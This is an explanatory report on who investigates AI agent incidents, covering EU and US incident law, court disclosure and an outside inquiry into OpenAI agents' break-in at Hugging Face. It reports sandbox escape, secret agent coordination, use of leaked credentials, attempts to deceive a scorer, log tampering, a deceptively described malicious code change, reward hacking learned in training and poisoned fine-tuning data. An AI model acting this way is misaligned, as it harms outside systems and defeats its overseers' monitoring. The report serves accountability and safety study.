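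Many agent incidents come from a problem in one company's layer, such as a false document, a broken permission check or a server fault. A responsibility table should lead investigators to these problems fairly quickly. The table helps least with misalignment that appears only under certain instructions, because each company can inspect its own layer and find nothing that looks broken.

### Assigning responsibility without finding the cause

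Supporters of responsibility tables can reply that a rule can set beforehand who must stop the agent, who must compensate the client and who must repair each component, so the tables do not need to identify a cause. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay $812.02. The tribunal did not have to find out why the chatbot had made the mistake, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website.

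This is a good reply when it comes to compensation. It would be unfair to make a client wait for months while two companies compare training records and retrieval logs. Assigning responsibility in advance also speeds up the response, because somebody has clear authority to switch the agent off. CoSAI's stated aim is to replace arguments about fault with questions about which layer's controls failed and who has to repair them.

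If the advisory firm pays its clients and adds a stricter permission check, it has met its responsibilities. That may not prevent the next incident, because the same model may be recommending the same product at another firm. A repair made without knowing the cause can also fail. In Anthropic's replays, evidence of a real target changed its models' behaviour very little, while an explicit note from the operator stopped one of them completely, so a company that had guessed at the remedy could easily have chosen the wrong one. CoSAI's question about failed controls may also have no answer if every control worked as designed and the model still did harm.

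A table also does little by itself to make companies comply. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to contracts and to laws such as the EU's AI Act, and tells organisations to make sure their contracts cover these issues.

Assigning responsibility for evidence as carefully as responsibility for controls would help. CoSAI partly does this, since it wants proof that each party has done its job. But its sample list of what to obtain from a model's developer consists of documents that mostly exist before any incident, such as model cards (published descriptions of a model), training data documentation and security test results. The list for cloud and platform companies includes a commitment on incident response, which the developer's list lacks.

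A table designed for investigations would name who must preserve and supply each kind of record, and how quickly. These duties would apply regardless of who was at fault. For example, the developer would have to confirm the model version even if the incident was later traced to a document in the advisory firm's own retrieval store.

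## What the law requires each company to record, report and disclose

A deployer whose contract does not cover evidence has to rely on whatever the law requires. In the EU and in the US states with AI incident laws, companies mostly have to report to regulators, not to one another. No general rule requires a deployer to tell the model's developer about an incident, or the developer to tell the deployer why it happened. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Starting in December 2027, it will require deployers of some systems to notify the system provider, and the provider has to investigate.

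### When an assistant counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are mainly AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in an annex. The listed financial purposes are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Investment advice isn't listed, so the advisory firm's assistant is probably not high-risk, even though it can move clients' money. To see how the duties would work, suppose the firm also uses the assistant to decide which clients qualify for a loan.

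If the firm bought the assistant for that purpose from an application maker, the maker is the system provider and the firm is the deployer. If the firm built the assistant itself on a developer's model, the firm is both system provider and deployer.

Under Article 25, a firm can also become the system provider without meaning to, for example if it starts assessing loan applicants with a general assistant that was not high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of use might be enough to meet this condition.

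### Duties in force and duties still to come

The EU postponed many of these duties shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
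|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation about a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Developer | System providers that build on the model, and regulators on request | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Incident reports on the most capable models (Article 55) | Developer | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Reporting and investigating serious incidents (Article 73) | System provider | National authorities | 2 August 2026 on paper |
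| Keeping logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | System provider and deployer | Authorities can ask the system provider for its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of a serious incident (Article 26) | Deployer | System provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Written agreement on information and access (Article 25) | System provider and its suppliers, including the developer | Each other | 2 December 2027 |

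The last three dates apply to uses on the annex's list, such as credit decisions. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. The amendments did not postpone it, but they postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that any system provider has to report under it before December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will also stay outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design.

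### Logs and the deployer's notice

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a credit assistant could comply without saving every retrieved document or any reasoning trace.

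The system provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial firms keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. These rules do not bind a developer that only supplies the model, so it can delete its own copy of the conversations much sooner.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests a more demanding test than the Act's. A company should pick one important task its agent performs and see whether it can identify, from records alone, the agent's instructions, its model and configuration, the credentials it used, the outsiders it contacted and the actions that needed approval. It should also check which of these records would still exist 90 days later, and which ones anybody, including the agent, could edit. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident,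 the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so investigators needed records that the agent could not change.

Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the system provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer does not have to inform the model's developer unless the developer is also the system provider. A deployer that only suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system.

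Under Article 20, a system provider that learns of such a risk must immediately investigate the causes "in collaboration with the reporting deployer". This is the closest the Act comes to giving the deployer a right to a joint investigation, but it does not entitle the deployer to a copy of the findings.

### What the developer owes to companies that build on its model

The system provider may be unable to investigate without the developer's help, so Article 25 requires the two to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the system provider must investigate serious incidents, the agreement should cover help with investigations. A company that breaches this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

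The agreement can still leave out reasoning traces and training records. Article 25 does not mention them, and a developer could argue that the system provider can comply without them. The deployer can't enforce the agreement because it is not a party to it.

Article 53 already applies, whether or not the finished system is high-risk. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give system providers enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation covers such matters as the model's intended tasks, its input formats, and the type and origin of its training data. This helps a company choose or install a model, but is unlikely to explain why the model recommended one fraudulent product.

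The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show compliance, goes slightly further. Developers that sign it commit to answering system providers' requests for additional information, normally within 14 days. The information must be necessary for understanding the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or for complying with the Act. An application maker could ask, for example, whether a known weakness makes the model follow instructions hidden in documents. If it gets no answer, it can complain to the AI Office. A firm that only uses the finished product has no equivalent right.

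### Reporting and investigating a serious incident

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses, such as an unauthorised transfer that the bank blocks. If the transfer goes through, the firm would have to judge whether a client's lost savings amount to serious harm to property.

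The system provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest dates are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*:

- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

These periods can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week before telling the application maker may use up half of the maker's time to report. The maker can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

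The system provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable for AI agents because the obvious repairs, such as deleting a document or changing the model, can make a replay impossible. The rule applies to the system provider but not to a developer that updates the model for everyone.

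Under Article 73, system providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws must report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the advisory firm built its own credit assistant, it might fall into this group, because financial law already requires it to report major computer incidents.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form for Article 73 in 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the final guidance was due to apply from August 2026. According to a critique in Tech Policy Press, the draft focuses on one agent failing on one occasion and assumes a simple link between one cause and one incident. That is a serious weakness when several agents contribute to an incident, as they did in the UK institute's tests.

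### Incidents involving the most capable models

Article 55 puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers less afraid to report.

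The Code of Practice adds deadlines for signatories of five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories also commit to a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. This is the closest any current rule comes to requiring a developer to explain what went wrong inside its model. But the analysis goes to the AI Office, and the deployer has no right to see it.

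The developer also has to know that an incident has happened. Signatories must offer channels for system providers, users and others to report incidents, but these parties do not have to use them. If the advisory firm does not report the incident, its conversations may look to the developer like ordinary financial advice.

Misbehaviour that has not yet caused harm may not need reporting. OpenAI told the Commission about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had stolen anything or demonstrated measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied. The law gives developers the least reason to report incidents like this, even though they can be important evidence of misalignment.

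Another dispute concerns models that no customer can use yet. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI says an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that OpenAI did have to report that incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones.

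Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

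### Incident laws in California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws cover only developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues set out. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
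- harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

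| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

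Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and also imposes its duties on large frontier developers.

The advisory firm's incident would not meet this definition. Nobody died, and the losses were far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of event is the only one that does not require actual harm, but the model has to deceive its developer, so an agent that deceived only the firm and its clients would not qualify. These laws do not require the firm to report anything, and neither state requires the developer to answer the firm's questions. California accepts reports from the public, so the firm could choose to submit one.

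Even some of the best-known incidents may fall outside these laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the break-in at Hugging Face to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. When developers do report, the states have limited means of checking those reports. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that both laws require summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, but not the underlying test data, and that neither law included a way to verify the summaries independently.

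### Seven disadvantages in court

If regulators do not find the cause, an injured client can sue and ask the court to order disclosure. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies usually have and their challengers usually lack. The last column applies their list to the advisory firm's client.

| Source of asymmetry | What it includes | What the client could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
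| Model | Weights, activations, or a way to query the model | Replay the bad recommendation on the right version |
| Data | Training data, human feedback and test data | Look for planted examples of the fraudulent product |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions | Find out what training rewarded |
| Logs | Records of the system in use | Show what input led to the transfer |
| Expertise | Specialists in building and testing AI | Ask for the right records, or challenge the company's experts |
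| Compute | Enough computing power for large tests | Repeat a replay thousands of times, or retrain a model |
| Infrastructure | Software tools for analysing models | Search a large body of evidence efficiently |

The firm would be better off than its client because it has its own logs and perhaps some technical staff, but it has most of the client's disadvantages in relation to the developer.

Cen and colleagues argue that people pay too little attention to expertise, compute and infrastructure. This seems right for AI agents, because even if a court ordered a developer to hand over its training data, the client would be unable to analyse it. A lack of independent experts can also leave a court dependent on the developer's own evidence. In a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software, the software's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The court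 allowed the defence to examine the code.

An inquiry can end early if logs are missing. Canadian immigration officers used a tool that displayed visa applications in spreadsheets, and they deleted the spreadsheets daily. When a rejected applicant went to court, the spreadsheets no longer existed, and the court considered the officers' notes and the tool's risk score irrelevant.

A claimant can sometimes avoid the technical dispute. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth over an algorithm that they said had overruled doctors and cut off care. The insurer said the algorithm was only a guide. The families' contract claims could proceed because the company's policies promised that physicians would make the decisions. The advisory firm's client could similarly argue that the firm had promised not to move money without approval. That may well be the quickest way to get compensation, but the court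 would then not need to find out why the model favoured the fraudulent product.

Settlements can have the same effect. Cen and colleagues found that when courts ordered disclosure and it revealed clear flaws, the parties often settled. They propose that judges decide what access to order by asking whether the evidence is relevant and necessary, and whether the burden of producing it is proportionate.

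### Disclosure under the EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive should make it easier for some injured people to get evidence. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

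Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This eases the problem of needing evidence to justify asking for it, because the claimant only has to show that the claim is plausible, not prove it. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a client faced with millions of lines of logs.

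Article 10 then tells courts when to presume that a product was defective:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage

If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. In especially complex cases, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. It can do so only if the claimant shows that the point is likely and still finds it excessively difficult to prove after any disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

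The claimant can sue the system provider as the manufacturer, and probably the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. Suing the developer could make it much easier to get evidence from it, because courts give companies more protection from disclosure when they are not parties to the case.

But the Directive would probably not help the advisory firm's client, because it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as money put into a fraudulent product. Businesses cannot claim under it, so neither the firm nor PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted, could use it. The Commission had proposed a separate directive with similar rules on evidence for other claims involving AI, which might have included claims for lost savings, but withdrew it in 2025.

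For claims that qualify, the presumptions could help or hinder an investigation. A developer with a good explanation has a strong reason to produce it, since otherwise it may lose the case. But a developer that expects the explanation to be embarrassing might prefer to accept the presumption and compensate the victim, which would keep the cause secret.

### How the financial agent's root cause could go unexamined

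In the financial-agent scenario, the firm could find the false entry in its retrieval store, but only the developer could find the poisoned fine-tuning data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that model developers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence to investigators who lack access.

If the assistant only gives investment advice and carries out transactions, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply. The firm could compensate its clients, meet its duties under financial law and never contact the developer. The application maker could hold all the documentation that Article 53 requires without learning anything about the poisoned examples. The developer would not know there was an incident to report because nobody had told it.

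The outcome could be much the same if the assistant also made loan decisions, even in 2028, when the high-risk rules are in force. The firm would notify the application maker on the day it found the unauthorised transfer. The maker would report to the national authority within 15 days, then examine the logs and find the false entry and a weak permission check. It would tell the authority before deleting the entry and tightening the check. When it asked the developer about known weaknesses, the developer could truthfully say it knew of none that fitted the incident.

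The maker could then complete its report. Article 73 requires "necessary investigations" and corrective action, but does not specify how far back the investigation must go or require anyone to examine the model's training. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. But it might see no reason to ask when it has a plausible explanation and a repair is already in place.

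The maker could catch this mistake by replaying the harmful conversations without the false entry, and the developer could catch it by replaying them on the model as it was before fine-tuning. The Act does not expressly require either test, so the maker should write the developer's test into its Article 25 agreement.

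## Investigation by independent outsiders

Incident laws mostly leave companies to investigate themselves. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records. Because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, the researchers did not have to gather evidence from two separate companies, but they needed OpenAI's permission for everything they saw.

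### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. But the agents installed software through a shared package store, Artifactory. They left messages for one another there and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They then used login credentials that people had left exposed online to get into Hugging Face.

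From its own side, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. But it had only black-box access to the agents, without their instructions, their reasoning or most of their messages to one another, and at first it did not know whose agents they were.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
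|---|---|
| 11 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere |
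| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were involved |

It took nine days from the first command to discover whose agents had sent it. The companies made the connection by comparing their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. According to OpenAI, the alert on 19 July came from a separate attack that agents made on OpenAI's own infrastructure. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, identifying them might have taken much longer.

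### Six days at OpenAI

METR published its call for independent investigations of such incidents on 28 July and agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation that followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimate was worth about $400,000.

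The agreement set seven questions. Six resembled questions about the agents' actions and reasoning that METR had proposed the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three of METR's questions: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs.

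OpenAI chose the period as well, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything the investigators examined dated from 7 July or later. They worked mainly from two sets of records:

- a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 distinct messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the full reasoning trace of one agent

They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

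METR had wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, but they could not run the main one, an unreleased research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out replays on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. Investigators could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they could not change one message and see whether the agent would still have joined.

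The return visits improved the evidence considerably. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They could learn little from that sample about agents that used the message board but did not attack anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board. To check this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

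On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was the name of an agent organising many of the others. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not give them the flag. They started looking for ways to cheat, found the board, and divided up the work. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

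The agents had quickly worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they wanted to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attackers went into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had not actually set up any such check.

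In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, citing the research's value to other agents and showing a general inclination to help their "peers". To get information for the others, some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing. This is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own test, although the agents recruiting volunteers often picked ones with little left to lose. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that the investigators' search found only three to six agents that even briefly considered alerting a human.

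Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found small, obvious tests of such tampering in about 7% of the transcripts. They found no sign of anything more ambitious, but they could not rule out tampering good enough to escape notice.

### AI agents as assistants to the investigators

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not read 1,300 of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then tried to check the important parts by hand, but often could not, because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

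The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

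GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no evidence that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They consider a careful human reader more reliable, and they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident. But they say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. A model from a different developer would have been a useful second reader, at least as a check on loyalty between copies of the same model, but OpenAI would have had to agree to send its transcripts to a competitor.

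### Two accounts of the same incident

OpenAI published its own technical report, based partly on the outside investigators' work. They did not see the report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | From early May to late July |
| Main reason for the attack | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the test |
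| Impossible tasks | Cite an estimate that 30–40% of targets cannot be exploited as intended | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board |
| Origins in training | Out of scope | Training had rewarded cheating, probing and improvised communication |
| Earlier warnings | Out of scope | Describes several, and says a review of its processes continues |

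The disagreement about the reason for the attack matters because the right fix depends on that reason. If the agents mainly wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the problem by hiding the answers better and removing the impossible tasks. If they mainly wanted to defeat the scorer, the same tendency could appear wherever an automated system checks an agent's work, even if there are no answers to steal. The outsiders' account seems more convincing because they traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and read the surrounding reasoning. However, they relied on AI readers to do this. OpenAI also acknowledges that agents tried to trick the automated graders.

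Only OpenAI could report on training. It reviewed millions of its models' past runs and found that the main model had learned several relevant habits. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where OpenAI kept the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI reports that this kind of cheating and probing the surrounding computer systems for weaknesses both became more common over the training runs behind the model.

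The message board also had precedents. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that some of them generalised from this to improvised channels. On 12 May, an agent in training that could not find a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes and write their own. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms rose sharply.

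This explanation is plausible and much fuller than one a deployer could have produced. But it rests mostly on trends, and two things can rise together during training without one causing the other. OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining from an earlier checkpoint with the faulty tasks removed. Outsiders have not checked the trends. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training the agents to collaborate could explain their behaviour, but the investigators had no authority to pursue this.

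OpenAI also reports that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated the test with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. This suggests that the software around a model can greatly affect its behavior. But a company that connects directly to the model and writes its own short system prompt may not get the same protection, and no independent investigator has examined the result.

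Neither inquiry offers an independent account of the decisions OpenAI made before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decisions and safety culture. The outsiders' report could not make up for this because OpenAI's process was outside its scope.

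### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report except the scope and terms of their work. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to OpenAI, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators could say where something important had been removed, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

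The investigators also worried about a less visible influence. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they admit that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and editing, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They were honest to disclose this, but investigators who depend on developers for future access will always have some reason to soften their criticism.

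Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, objected in The Guardian that the only people known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police, and several state attorneys general had shown interest, but no government agency had both the expertise and the job of finding out what happened.

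This criticism soon gained force. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, published on 4 September, Irwin (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had kept quiet for weeks about their agents' takeover of the German wiki in May. The officials therefore probably knew of it before the outsiders published on 26 August. The incident fell outside the dates OpenAI had chosen. The outsiders' agreement also would not have let them investigate whether agents used the Hugging Face message board to attack anyone else.

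But Wijk and colleagues make a good case that they were right to start early, even on limited terms. OpenAI's staff were still working out what had happened, and could answer the investigators' questions and collect data for them. The investigators arrived eight days after the public disclosure, read full reasoning traces that OpenAI does not give to customers, and got more data each time they pointed out a gap. An agency with legal powers might have taken longer to negotiate access, and a company under compulsion might have handed over only what the order named. Wijk and colleagues hope the inquiry will set a precedent, and it is a valuable one for starting quickly, though a much weaker one for who should set the questions.

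### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR broader terms for the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems from Irregular's test environments. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can continue if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

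The wider choice of transcripts is an important improvement because it lets METR look for a pattern, which the OpenAI agreement ruled out. METR would also benefit from Irregular's records of how the environments became connected to the internet. If the eight weeks began in September, they ended in November, but METR had published no findings on these incidents by early December.

It is less clear whether a second review is still planned. In August, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR, in a passage that covered both the incidents in Irregular's environments and the UK AI Security Institute's. The agreement it announced in September covers only the Irregular incidents.

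Two other METR projects at Anthropic show how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR much more information, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

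The same thing could easily happen with a root cause in training, since the details of how a developer rewards its models are what competitors would most like to know. A deployer might then learn that training caused the behaviour but not which reward was responsible. That would justify changing models, but the deployer couldn't judge whether the developer's repair will work.

### How air accident investigators use manufacturers

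Arnold and Llerena want the United States to create a federal body for AI incidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can order people to hand over evidence and testify, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

The NTSB has the same difficulty as anyone investigating an AI agent, because the people who understand an aircraft best work for the company that built it. It deals with this through its *party system*, in which it invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to become parties to a crash investigation. These are typically the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by law. Technical staff from each party join groups that examine subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders,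 and an NTSB investigator leads each group.

The parties help establish the facts and can submit their own proposed conclusions, but they do not take part in the NTSB's analysis or decide the probable cause. They cannot send lawyers or insurers, and only the NTSB may release information about the investigation. In 2024, the NTSB found that Boeing had given journalists details of the investigation into a 737 that lost a panel in flight. The agency cut off Boeing's access to investigative information, but Boeing remained a party and still had to supply evidence.

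| | OpenAI inquiry | NTSB party system |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to investigate | The developer | The NTSB, under federal law |
| Who sets the questions and dates | The developer and the investigators, by agreement | The NTSB |
| How investigators get evidence | By asking | By asking, or by subpoena |
| The company's experts | Answer questions and collect data | Work in groups led by the NTSB |
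| The company's control over the report | Can remove non-public information | Can submit its views |

The party system has conflicts of interest. In 1999, the research institute RAND warned that parties often expect to be defendants in lawsuits over the same crash, and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts. A body investigating AI incidents would depend on the developer even more than the NTSB depends on the manufacturer, because very few people outside the leading developers have trained a model as large as theirs.

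The system would still suit the advisory firm's incident fairly well. An investigator could name the firm, the application maker, the developer and any cloud host as parties. One group could examine the retrieval store and the permission checks, and another could replay the recorded conversations on earlier versions of the model. The developer's engineers would help run the tests but would not write the conclusion.

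US law also bars litigants from using the NTSB's final reports in lawsuits for damages, although courts can still admit much of the factual evidence. A similar rule for AI might make developers more candid about training errors. Arnold and Llerena suggest other protections: clear conditions for opening an investigation, a scope limited to the incident, legal protection for some confidential information, and one agency with priority so that a company does not face several inquiries at once.

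### Testimony and bills in Congress

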